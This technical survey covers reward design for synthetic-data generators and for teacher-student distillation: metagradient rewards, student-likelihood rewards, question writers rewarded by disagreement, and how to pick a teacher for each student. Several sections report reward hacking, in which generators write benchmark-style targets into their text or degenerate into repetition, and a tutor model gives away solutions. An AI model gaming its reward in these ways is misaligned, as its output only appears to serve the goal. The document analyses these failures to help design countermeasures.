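Suppose a student has a single weight $\theta$ that starts at 0, and its score is $-(\theta-1)^2$, which is highest at $\theta=1$. In one training step, three texts move the weight by +0.1, +0.3 and −0.2, to 0.2. The slope of the score there is 1.6, and multiplying each change by it gives rewards of 0.16, 0.48 and −0.32. With a single reward for the whole set, every text, including the harmful third one, would get +0.36, the improvement in score from −1 to −0.64.

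To see why this is a sensible reward, suppose the generator's weights $\phi$ change a little, so that it writes some texts more often and others less often. Measuring the effect directly would require new texts and a new student. Thrush and colleagues instead keep the old texts and change how much each one counts, using $w_i = p_\phi(x_i)/p_{\text{old}}(x_i)$. A text that the new generator would write 10% more often then counts 10% more. The chain rule gives:

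$$\nabla_\phi S = \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial w_i}\, \nabla_\phi w_i = \sum_i r_i\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x_i)$$

The last step holds when the new and old generators are still the same. The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which each text has its own multiplier.

Reweighting is only an approximation to sampling new texts. Counting a text twice has the same average effect on the student's gradient as drawing it twice as often, but it produces a different amount of random variation between batches. Thrush and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the generator's gradient is at most of the order

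$$\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}$$

where $\eta$ is the student's learning rate, $B$ the batch size and $T$ the number of training steps. The error is therefore small when the batches are large and the total amount of training is modest.

The theorem assumes that the student trains by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. It also assumes that the loss is smooth and convex, so there are no poor local minima where training could get stuck. A language model's loss isn't convex in its weights, and the successful experiments didn't use SGD. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't guarantee it.

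### A QR code in the weights

Thrush and colleagues chose strange targets to test how precisely generated text can control a student. In one experiment, the generator was a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights that paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and the student was GPT-2. The target was a QR code in a 21-by-21 corner of GPT-2's output weight matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Training on the paraphrases was supposed to raise some of these 441 weights and lower others, so that the pattern of increases and decreases matched the code.

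After 200 updates to the generator, its paraphrases produced a code that a phone could scan. Each update used a 96-step training run, and the 200 runs supplied nearly 20 million rewards. The researchers had the resources to run this experiment only once, and they didn't check the result on articles outside the generator's training set.

They did make that check in a smaller experiment, where the target was a picture of the number 67 in 42 weights. The first generator came close, and a second one, trained on a different sample of articles, got every pixel right. Its paraphrases still looked mostly normal, which matters because training data can have hidden effects. Generators whose rewards came from training runs of one or eight steps did worse on the full 96-step test, so shortening the inner run saves computation but worsens the results.

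All of these successes used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients. When the researchers replaced Adam with SGD in the student's training, the generator couldn't draw the picture. It also never changed language in the experiment that rewarded English paraphrases for improving a student's German, Spanish, French or Italian. They tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD, so a badly chosen rate is probably not the reason. With a single SGD step, the metagradient only measures whether a text's gradient points the same way as the gradient that improves the score. Adam adds further terms, but Thrush and colleagues don't show which of them is responsible for the better results.

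Saying that SGD failed slightly overstates the result. The researchers later trained Llama 3.2 Instruct on 10 million tokens from each generator and measured its perplexity on Spanish stories. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training text | Perplexity on Spanish stories |
|---|---|
| None | 204 |
| Paraphrases from the untrained generator | 218 |
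| Generator rewarded by metagradients, with Adam | 31 |
| Generator rewarded by metagradients, with SGD | 54 |
| Generator rewarded by a language classifier | 368 |
| Real Spanish stories from the same collection | 18 |

The SGD generator wrote in the wrong language, yet its text still cut the perplexity by almost three quarters. The classifier was a bad proxy because it rewarded each text for looking Spanish, and the generator ended up repeating variations of "el año en el año" ("the year in the year") until the end of the text. Training on these texts left the student much worse at Spanish than when it started.

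Metagradients avoid this failure because they measure the effect on a student, but they don't protect anything the score doesn't measure. When the target was to shrink GPT-2's output weights, the generator's paraphrases turned into gibberish. In another experiment, the score was how well the student predicted one arbitrary 32-character identifier. The generator had never seen the identifier, but it learned to write it at the start of its texts. That was a legitimate solution there, but if the score came from a benchmark, the same process could put the benchmark's answers into the training data.

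### The student's likelihood of the solution

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, from Sakana AI, the student stays frozen while the teacher learns. The teacher gets a question together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects them. Because it already has the solution, it never faces a question it always fails. The program then puts the explanation after the question in the student's context, as if it were the student's own reasoning, and reads off the student's probabilities.

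Let $q$ be the question, $e$ the explanation and $y$ the solution. The first part of the reward measures how likely the student finds the solution after reading the explanation:

$$r_{\text{solution}} = \operatorname*{avg}_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, e, y_{<t}) + \alpha \min_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, e, y_{<t})$$

The second part measures how strange the explanation looks to a student that hasn't seen the solution. At each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's:

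$$k_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big( p_\phi(\cdot \mid q, y, e_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, e_{<t}) \big)$$

The full reward is then

$$r = r_{\text{solution}} - \lambda \big( \operatorname*{avg}_t k_t + \alpha \max_t k_t \big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

With the first part alone, the teacher could write "the answer is 408" as its explanation of 17 × 24. The student would then give 408 a high probability without having learned anything about multiplication. The second part penalizes this. Suppose the teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, gives the token "408" a probability of 0.95, and the student, which has only the question, gives it 0.02. If all the remaining probability goes to one other token, $k_t$ is 3.5. With the same teacher probability, $k_t$ is only 0.09 for an ordinary step such as "17 × 20 = 340", to which the student might give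 0.80.

The second part isn't enough on its own either, because an explanation made of bland, predictable sentences would score well without leading to the solution.

The maximum is there to stop the teacher from hiding a leap in a long text. If the jump to 408 is the only surprising token among 20, the average $k_t$ is 0.18, and padding the explanation to 200 tokens cuts it to 0.018, while the maximum stays at 3.5. The minimum in the first part similarly keeps one improbable token from being averaged out in a long solution.

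### A small teacher for larger students

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight model, and trained on just under 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. Another Qwen model of the same size served as the frozen student. After 125 updates, the researchers had the teacher write explanations for all the problems and fine-tuned new students on its unedited output. For comparison, they used explanations of the same problems from DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model. Another company had cleaned up those explanations for training. The table gives the average score across two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and MATH 500, and one set of graduate-level science questions, GPQA Diamond.

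| Explanations used for training | 7-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| 1,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.4 | 65.6 |
| 1,000 from the 7-billion teacher | 47.4 | 71.4 |
| 17,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6 | 71.5 |
| 17,000 from the 7-billion teacher | 49.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher's explanations did better in every comparison, including for a student more than four times the teacher's size. The lead with the full set is not very convincing by itself, because it was a single problem for each student and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The lead was larger with 1,000 explanations, at 5 to 6 points.

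A comparison with a teacher of the same size is more informative about the reward. The researchers trained another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model in the usual way, to solve problems from scratch, and used its solutions as training data. A student trained on these solutions, and then through its own reinforcement learning, averaged 38.6, slightly below the original model. The average was 43.9 when GPT-4.1 mini tidied up the solutions first, and 50.5 when the student started from the specialised teacher's explanations instead.

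The researchers also tested directly whether a higher reward means a better lesson. Before the teacher had any reinforcement learning with this reward, they had it write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by reward. They then trained 16 students, the first on all the top-ranked explanations, the second on all those ranked second, and so on. The correlation between rank and the student's final performance was above 0.89. Training on the top-ranked explanations gave about 90% of the gain from training on DeepSeek-R1's.

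That experiment matters because the reward measures what the student can predict with the explanation in front of it, not what it can do afterwards on a new problem. The ranking result suggests that the two are correlated for ordinary explanations, but it is weaker evidence about explanations from a teacher that has trained hard against the reward. When the reward's terms were badly balanced, the researchers saw teachers produce repetitive and overlong explanations.

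The reward also favours text to which the student already assigns high probability. This helps to discourage explanations like some of DeepSeek-R1's low-scoring ones, which refer to a calculator that the student doesn't have. But the student would also assign low probability to a useful method it has never seen, so the same term could discourage a teacher from introducing one.

### Disagreement within reach

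The student-likelihood reward needs a solution to every question. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does without solutions by using a stronger model as the teacher in on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, so the method needs only questions. A third model, which starts as a copy of the student, writes the questions. Its reward depends on how much the teacher could correct in the student's answer.

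For each new question, a frozen copy of the student writes one answer. At every token of that answer, the program compares the student's and the teacher's probabilities. Let $A_t$ be the student's $K$ most likely next tokens and $U_t$ the combined list of both models' top $K$. The score has two ingredients:

$$\delta_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big( \bar{p}_T \,\|\, \bar{p}_S \big) \text{ over } U_t, \qquad \omega_t = \sum_{v\in A_t} p_T(v)$$

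The bars mean that the program rescales each model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the list. So $\delta_t$ is the amount of disagreement, and $\omega_t$ is the share of the teacher's probability that falls on tokens the student was already considering. The score for the token is

$$s_t = \min\left( \frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1 \right) \omega_t$$

where $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a high but not extreme level of disagreement, the 95th percentile in the student's answers to 200 of its own questions.

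Suppose the student is counting seating arrangements and is about to write the number of items to arrange. The table shows its probabilities and those of two possible teachers. This example uses $\delta_{\text{ref}} = 1$ and, for simplicity, $K = 2$ instead of the $K = 16$ that Sun and colleagues use.

| Next token | Student | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
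| 5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Teacher 1 and the student have the same top two tokens, 3 and 4. Rescaled to sum to 1 over those two, the teacher's probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11 and the student's are 0.33 and 0.67. The disagreement is 0.89 ln(0.89/0.33) + 0.11 ln(0.11/0.67), or about 0.67. The teacher puts 0.90 of its probability on the student's two candidates, so the score is 0.67 × 0.90, or about 0.61.

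Teacher 2 differs from the student far more, with $\delta_t$ of about 2.0, but it puts only 0.08 of its probability on the student's top candidates. The first factor is capped at 1, so the score is 0.08. The distillation step then trains the student only on those candidates, so it can do little to pass on the teacher's preference for any other token.

The reward for a question adds up these scores over an answer of $L$ tokens:

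$$R = \frac{P_{\text{len}}\, P_{\text{div}}}{\sqrt{L}} \sum_{t=1}^{L} s_t$$

Without the division by $\sqrt{L}$, an answer twice as long would receive twice the reward for the same average score. The factor $P_{\text{len}}$ falls from 1 to 0.7 as the answer approaches the limit of 7,168 tokens. $P_{\text{div}}$ penalises repetition among the 64 questions in a batch. The program groups questions with similar wording and reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. If all 64 were near copies, they would all get zero.

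### What better questions added

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics as the teacher. They kept the distillation procedure the same for every set of questions and averaged the results over six mathematics tests.

| Questions used for distillation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 25.7 |
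| The student's own questions, without optimisation | 41.1 |
| Questions from R-Zero's procedure | 42.3 |
| Real questions | 43.0 |
| The 20% of real questions with the most disagreement | 44.1 |
| Questions optimised with the reward | 46.2 |
| None (the teacher itself) | 48.4 |

Distillation with unoptimised questions added 15.4 points, and optimising the questions added another 5.1. R-Zero, which rewards questions for suiting the student's ability, gained much less over the unoptimised questions, but its reward was designed for reinforcement learning rather than distillation. Sun and colleagues used one of the six tests to choose each method's best checkpoint, so the averages slightly overstate every method's performance.

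Sun and colleagues tested whether a stronger model could simply write the questions itself, using programming tasks and a different pair of 4-billion-weight Qwen3 models. Before any training with the reward, the teacher's questions were better than the student's on two of three tests. Neither set matched the questions from a writer that started as the student and was trained with the reward. A writer that started as the teacher and got the same training did about as well, but wasn't consistently better. So training the writer for a particular student mattered more than starting with a stronger writer. The evidence is learning curves for one pair of models, with no measure of variation between runs.

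A second and third round of writing questions for the improved student added little. On a related programming task, the average rose from 29.0 to 40.5 in the first round and only to 41.0 after the third.

Sun and colleagues also checked the proxy against actual learning, using real questions so that no writer could have exploited it. For each of 1,500 questions, they updated the same student once and measured how much closer it came to the teacher on a separate set of questions. This gain had a correlation of 0.75 with the question's average score. The correlation fell to 0.40 after they controlled for answer length, how often the student was right, and how uncertain the student was, so these simpler properties accounted for much of it.

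They then sorted about 16,500 questions into five groups by score and trained students on each group with the same number of tokens. Average accuracy rose from 41.1% for the lowest group to 43.5% for the fourth, then fell to 43.1% for the highest. Higher-scoring questions are generally better, but selecting for the very highest scores doesn't seem worthwhile.

The evidence for the "within reach" part is mixed. Disagreement alone predicted learning almost as well as the full score, with a correlation of 0.73, and the two measures rank real questions in nearly the same order. But when Sun and colleagues left $\omega_t$ out of the writer's reward, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 6.2 points. One possible explanation is that few real questions cause disagreement beyond the student's reach, but a writer rewarded for any disagreement learns to produce such questions.

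### Comparing the costs and loopholes

| Method | Student computation for rewards | Reference answers | Ways to raise the reward without teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Policy Gradient | One training run per generator update, differentiated from end to end | Target data for the score, but no answers for the generated texts | Writing out the target data |
| Student likelihood | One reading of each explanation and solution | A solution to every question | Stating the solution, padding, repetition |
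| *Ask to Distill* | One answer to each question, which the teacher then reads | None, but a stronger model is necessary | Questions with long answers, near copies, confusing questions |

Dataset Policy Gradient requires the most computation of the three. Thrush and colleagues had to use GPT-2, a small model from 2019, whenever the student trained for more than one step. The student-likelihood teacher trained on about 128,000 explanations, all scored without changing the student's weights. The question writer in *Ask to Distill* needed only 3,840 scored questions, although each one involved writing a full answer. The three papers don't compare their rewards with one another, so it isn't known which gives the most learning for a fixed amount of computation.

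A developer with worked solutions can use the student-likelihood reward, and one with a stronger model can use disagreement. SOAR has neither a stronger model nor checked answers to the teacher's questions, so only metagradients could replace its reward directly. The score would have to be the probability the student gives to the correct answers to the hard problems, because a count of correct answers has no gradient. Thrush and colleagues didn't try this, and their experiments didn't involve reasoning.

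Each loophole in the table has a countermeasure, but some are only partial. In *Ask to Distill*, the length penalty never fully cancels the advantage of a longer answer. If the average token score stays the same, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens still raises the reward by about 35%. The trained writer didn't exploit this. The student's answers to the writer's questions were 20% shorter than its answers to real questions, and their total score was 28% higher.

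Confusing questions are harder to guard against. The reward doesn't depend on whether a question has an answer or whether the teacher can solve it, and two models may well disagree most on questions that make little sense. Sun and colleagues remove questions with missing context or broken formatting, but this filter would catch only the obvious cases.

### A learning gain that didn't discourage telling

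Proxies aren't the only rewards with such gaps. *The Assistance Dilemma* rewards a tutor for a measured gain in a student's success rate, and the researchers took care over the measurement. The student, a frozen Llama model with 8 billion weights, first attempts a variant of the problem 16 times. The tutor never sees the variant. The two then discuss the original problem for up to 22 turns, and the student attempts the variant 16 more times. For this second test, the program hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student can use only what it wrote itself. If the success rate rises, the gain is

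$$g = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

A student that goes from 25% to 55% has closed 0.30 of the 0.75 gap to 100%, so the gain is 0.4. The student's weights don't change, so this reward takes much less compute than SOAR's, but the "learning" exists only in the conversation.

A tutor trained on this reward alone handed over the solution in 61% of its conversations, even though doing so shouldn't help it under these conditions. Its simulated gain was the same as that of a tutor penalised for doing so. The researchers' explanation is that giving the solution no longer raised the reward but didn't lower it either. Language models start out with a strong habit of answering questions, and this reward did nothing to discourage it. Hiding the tutor's words may also not have fully removed the solution, because if the student repeats it in its own turn, the method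 is still there when the test begins.

The researchers solved this by having another language model check that the tutor says nothing false and doesn't give away the solution. If the tutor breaks either rule, a fixed penalty replaces the gain. With these rules, training raised a 4-billion-parameter tutor's win rate against human teachers on MathDial from 30% to 78%, according to an automatic judge that was not used in training.

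The same reward also discouraged a good habit of human tutors, who gradually withdraw their help and assign independent work. This helps students over many problems, but each training conversation covered just one, and the trained tutors learned to stop doing it.

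## When data from a stronger model helps a student and when it hurts

Developers often have a strong model write training data for a weaker one. This approach assumes that the stronger model makes fewer errors, that it knows more, and that the student can learn from any data the stronger model writes. The last assumption is the weakest. If all three held, the strongest available model would always be the best teacher, but SEAL's comparison with GPT-4.1's data gave a mixed result.

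### Fewer errors and more knowledge

Which of two models is more accurate depends on the questions. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as a teacher for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model. The student was more accurate than the teacher on the mathematics questions they had collected for training, so they switched to a weaker student for the mathematics experiment.

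Removing a teacher's errors may also help less than expected. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, trained three students with 3 to 4 billion weights on reasoning by DeepSeek V4 models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. For one version of the data, they gave the teacher the right answer whenever its own was wrong and had it revise its reasoning. This raised the students' average accuracy from 51.6% to 52.5% with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens, but lowered it from 52.8% to 52.7% with a limit of 2,048. Giving the teacher the answer to every question in advance made the data worse.

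The premise about knowledge has better support, because only a strong reasoner can supply correct solutions to some questions. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assigned each mathematics question to whichever of 15 teachers seemed best for a particular student. Some questions went to models that write long chains of reasoning. A good 7-billion-weight mathematics model that writes short solutions answered only 7.4% of those questions correctly, and reassigning them to that model lowered the student's average score by 1.3%.

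### Measuring how well a text fits a student

Whether a student can absorb a text depends partly on fit, which is how close the text is to what the student might have written itself. A common measure is the average log-probability that the student gives to the text's tokens:

$$F(y,\theta) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A value of −0.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.61, and −1.5 to 0.22. Zhang and colleagues call this measure learnability, but it differs from the learnability reward for question writers, which depends on how often a student solves a question.

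$F$ is the negative of the fine-tuning loss per token, so the student has the least to learn from the text that fits best. A developer therefore wants enough fit rather than the maximum.

As with the student-likelihood reward, an average can hide a single hard step. Suppose a student gives 99 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.9 and one crucial step a probability of 0.001. The average log-probability is −0.17. A solution in which every token has a probability of 0.84 gets the same score, although it has no surprising step and its wording is only slightly unfamiliar throughout. The student might learn something important from the first solution but only new phrasing from the second.

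### The capacity gap

In distillation, making the teacher better helps the student up to a point. After that, a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) argues that this relationship is a special case, and that the gap depends on how well each model can learn, not just on its size.

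The students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) on ordinary web text. The teacher's size and amount of training affected the student only through the teacher's loss on real text, $L_T$. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly are therefore interchangeable if they have the same loss.

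The formula for the student's own loss on real text, $L_S$, is:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}} \left( 1 + \left( \frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1} \right)^{1/f_1} \right)^{-c_1 f_1} \left( \frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}} \right)^{\gamma'}$$

The student has $N_S$ weights and trains on $D_S$ tokens. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would reach by training on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The predicted losses were within about 1% of the measured losses.

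Busbridge and colleagues chose this form to satisfy three conditions:

- A student with unlimited weights and data ends up with the teacher's loss, because the last bracket shrinks to zero.
- A hopeless teacher produces a hopeless student, however capable the student is.
- A teacher that is too good for its student makes the student worse.

The last condition comes from a trade-off. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls, but everything after the plus sign grows because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Eventually the student loses more from poor imitation than it gains from the better example. The constant $d_1$ determines where the behaviour changes, measured by the teacher's loss relative to what the student could achieve on its own.

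With positive constants, the formula always predicts a higher loss for the student than for its teacher, but the student did better than its teacher in some of the experiments.

Busbridge and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a better teacher can harm a student even if the student has unlimited data. A small invented example illustrates this. Suppose the target is a sum of three components, each with a coefficient of 1. A teacher can use one, two or all three components, but the squares of its coefficients can add up to at most 1. The student can represent only one component, and copies the teacher's coefficient for it.

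| Components available to the teacher | Teacher's coefficients | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.48 |

The better teacher spreads its limited total over more components, which leaves a smaller coefficient for its student to copy. The teacher's other components make up for this reduction, but the student can't use them. Busbridge and colleagues believe something similar happens in neural networks, though the proof doesn't cover them.

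Their results also show that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only under two conditions. The amount of data or compute must be below a threshold that grows with the size of the student, because ordinary training always catches up when given enough of either. The teacher must also already exist or have other uses. A developer who would have to train a teacher just to produce one student should train the student directly.

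All this concerns soft labels on web text. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to apply to students trained on text the teacher wrote, but say they can't be sure.

### Long reasoning and small students

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, provide more direct evidence about teacher-written text. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students could end up worse after training on long chains, or on a large teacher's chains, than after training on shorter chains or a smaller teacher's. The problem was usually less severe for models that specialised in mathematics, which suggests that a student needs some knowledge of the subject to follow an expert's reasoning.

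Goncharov and colleagues also got worse results from longer chains. They started shortening chains only to save memory, but ended up keeping just the first 8,192 characters of each. Their evidence comes from a single multiple-choice test, where long calculations may matter less than in competition mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that students trained only on a strong reasoning model's long chains of thought often repeated themselves without reaching an answer.

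### Dividing the writing between teacher and student

Huang and colleagues found a larger failure on programming problems. Qwen3-8B got worse at them after nine passes of fine-tuning on GPT-OSS-120B's responses to 80,000 prompts. The researchers first suspected poor responses, easy questions or leaked test problems, but eventually attributed the decline to a difference in style.

One explanation divides a solution into capability tokens and style tokens. Capability tokens make up its content, such as code, numbers and steps in an argument. Style tokens connect that content, such as "wait" or "okay, let's see". A model that has had a lot of reasoning training already writes this connecting text in a consistent style. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions forces that style to change, which doesn't help the model solve problems and may interfere with abilities it already has.

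Their method, TESSY, tries to keep the teacher's ideas and the student's style:

1. The student starts the solution and writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small classifier finds where the connecting text ends, and the program deletes everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues with up to 20 tokens, and another classifier cuts its text off where connecting text begins.
4. The two models alternate until the reasoning is complete, and the student writes the final answer.

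For example, the student might write "Alternatively, here's an idea:" and the teacher would supply the idea. When GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher, it wrote about 78% of the tokens.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores on two programming benchmarks after training on different kinds of data.

| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.35% | 18.75% |
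| Student, with the teacher picking the best of five attempts | 26.06% | 18.32% |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.26% | 14.22% |
| Teacher | 22.10% | 8.73% |
| Teacher for the reasoning, student for the final answer | 24.36% | 12.50% |
| Both in turn for the reasoning, teacher for the final answer | 24.36% | 11.85% |
| Both in turn for the reasoning, student for the final answer (TESSY) | 36.69% | 25.43% |

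Training on the teacher's data lowered the student's scores by 3.25 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro and 10.02 on OJBench. Training on TESSY's data raised them by 11.34 and 6.68 points, although the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* gives the LiveCodeBench-Pro gain as 11.25.

When the student wrote only the connecting phrases or only the final answers, its scores fell below their original level. It improved only when it wrote both. GPT-OSS-120B is better at programming than Qwen3-8B, yet the whole gain disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B wrote the final answers, which supports the explanation based on style.

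Style can't be the whole explanation, though. Training still did harm when the student wrote the solutions in its own style after seeing the teacher's answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that seeing the answer encourages shortcuts that make the reasoning worse.

TESSY's solutions were also 7,594 tokens shorter on average than GPT-OSS-120B's. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, TESSY's own solutions to the OJBench problems scored 11 points higher than the teacher's, and the teacher scored slightly higher only when it could use 64,000. Qwen3-8B also had a 40,000-token limit in the tests, so a student that learned to reason at the teacher's length might sometimes have run out of tokens. Some of TESSY's advantage may therefore come from shorter solutions.

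A simple comparison of vocabulary doesn't predict the damage either. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 were almost equally similar to Qwen3-8B in the words they used, scoring 0.849 and 0.846, where 1 means identical. But TESSY's advantage over the teacher's own data was 16.8 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and only 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1.

The same teacher can also help one student and harm another. GPT-OSS-120B's data raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a weaker reasoning model, from 17.6% to 24.2% on LiveCodeBench-Pro and from 5.8% to 11.4% on OJBench. It also helped the base version of Qwen3-8B, which lacked the later reasoning training. Huang and colleagues think the finished Qwen3-8B got worse because it had more careful training that the new data could undo.

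*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* found that base models had more trouble with strong teachers than instruction-tuned models did. This appears to conflict with the results here, but that study compared harder training data with easier data, whereas the losses here are relative to no further training. A base model can gain from a strong teacher and still gain more from an easier one. Qwen3-8B's base version did this, scoring 7.1 points higher on LiveCodeBench-Pro with TESSY's data than with the teacher's.

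### Copying a strong model or learning by trial and error

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model made a strong case for training smaller models on a stronger model's output. A Qwen base model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek concluded that smaller models do better by learning from a more powerful model than by going through large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

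Two conditions favoured copying in that experiment. The student was a base model with few reasoning habits to lose, and the comparison didn't count the compute used to train R1, which already existed. Busbridge and colleagues found distillation more efficient than ordinary training under certain conditions, one of which is that the teacher already exists.

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, got the opposite result with models already trained to follow instructions. They taught four models with 4 to 8 billion weights to use software tools such as calendars and banking systems. Most of the 13,517 training examples were conversations written by a 31-billion-weight Gemma model. In one condition, the students were fine-tuned to copy the conversations. In the other, they made their own tool calls, and a program rewarded calls that worked and matched the teacher's.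 The table gives scores on $\tau^2$-bench, which tests customer-service conversations.

| Student | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.0 | 19.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8 | 11.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.9 | 19.6 | 31.3 |

Fine-tuning on the same data harmed three of the four students, but using it as a source of tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning helped all four. Across this and two other benchmarks, reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. These results may slightly favor reinforcement learning, because Abdelaziz and colleagues chose its learning rate separately for each model and describe no such search for fine-tuning.

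They also replaced the Gemma teacher with Qwen3-32B and repeated the reinforcement learning on two students. Scores on $\tau^2$-bench changed by less than a point, and those on T-Eval, another test of tool use, by at most 1.4. Abdelaziz and colleagues describe the differences as noise, but one seems too large for that. The new teacher's data lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the BFCL benchmark by 6.4 points, more than half of the 10.2 points it had gained with the original teacher.

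The choice of teacher may matter elsewhere even if it made no difference here. The two teachers were about the same size, so the experiment didn't compare a strong teacher with a weak one. The students also wrote their own text during training, so they didn't need to imitate either teacher's style.

### Choosing a teacher for each question

Zhang and colleagues measured quality and fit separately, so their work gives the most direct comparison of the two. Their method, PerSyn, gives a teacher's answer this score:

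$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{quality}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{fit}}$$

The fit score is $F$, and both scores are rescaled to be comparable across teachers. For mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For general instructions, another model rates it. Suppose a large teacher's answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for fit, while a smaller teacher's scores 0.8 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the totals are 0.68 and 0.76, so the student should learn from the smaller teacher.

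With 50,000 prompts and 19 teachers, collecting every teacher's answer to every prompt would take 950,000 answers. PerSyn instead collects all the teachers' answers for only 2,500 prompts and uses them to train a router, a small model that reads a prompt and predicts a score $s$ for each teacher. The router learns from pairs of teachers, treating $\sigma(s_B - s_A)$ as the probability that teacher B's answer is better for the student than teacher A's, where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The router then assigns each prompt to a single teacher, which brings the total to fewer than 100,000 answers. Students did about as well with the router's choices as with choices based on every teacher's actual answers.

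The table compares PerSyn's scores with those of two simpler approaches, averaged over six tests of mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge. The middle column gives the scores for CAR, an earlier method that picks one teacher for each student by balancing quality and fit.

| Student | Strongest teacher | One suitable teacher (CAR) | A teacher for each prompt (PerSyn) |
|---|---|---|---|
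| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.51 | 32.77 | 34.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.82 | 49.21 | 50.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.45 | 31.41 | 32.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.38 | 57.17 | 58.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.37 | 32.99 | 34.81 |

The strongest teacher was the worst choice for every student. Picking one suitable teacher gave about half to three quarters of PerSyn's improvement, so a developer can get much of the benefit without training a router.

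Quality nevertheless mattered more than fit. Scores fell when Zhang and colleagues left out either one, but fell further when they left out quality. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.4, which gives quality the larger weight. These results are compatible because a smaller teacher's answer is often just as correct as the strongest teacher's, and fit is a good way to choose between correct answers.

### When quality matters more and when fit does

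Quality should come first when some candidate answers are right and others are wrong, or when only a strong model can solve the problem. Quality also matters more for a student with little previous training in the skill. Such a student has little existing behavior to disrupt and a lot to learn, which would explain why data from much stronger models helped DeepSeek's base model and the base version of Qwen3-8B.

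The match between the teacher's writing and the student's own style matters more as the student improves. A well-trained reasoning model learns less from another model's solutions, and training on them can do more harm by changing how it reasons. Long solutions add to the problem because they contain more text in an unfamiliar style, and a small student may not be able to follow them. The match hardly matters if the student uses the teacher's tasks but writes its own solutions.

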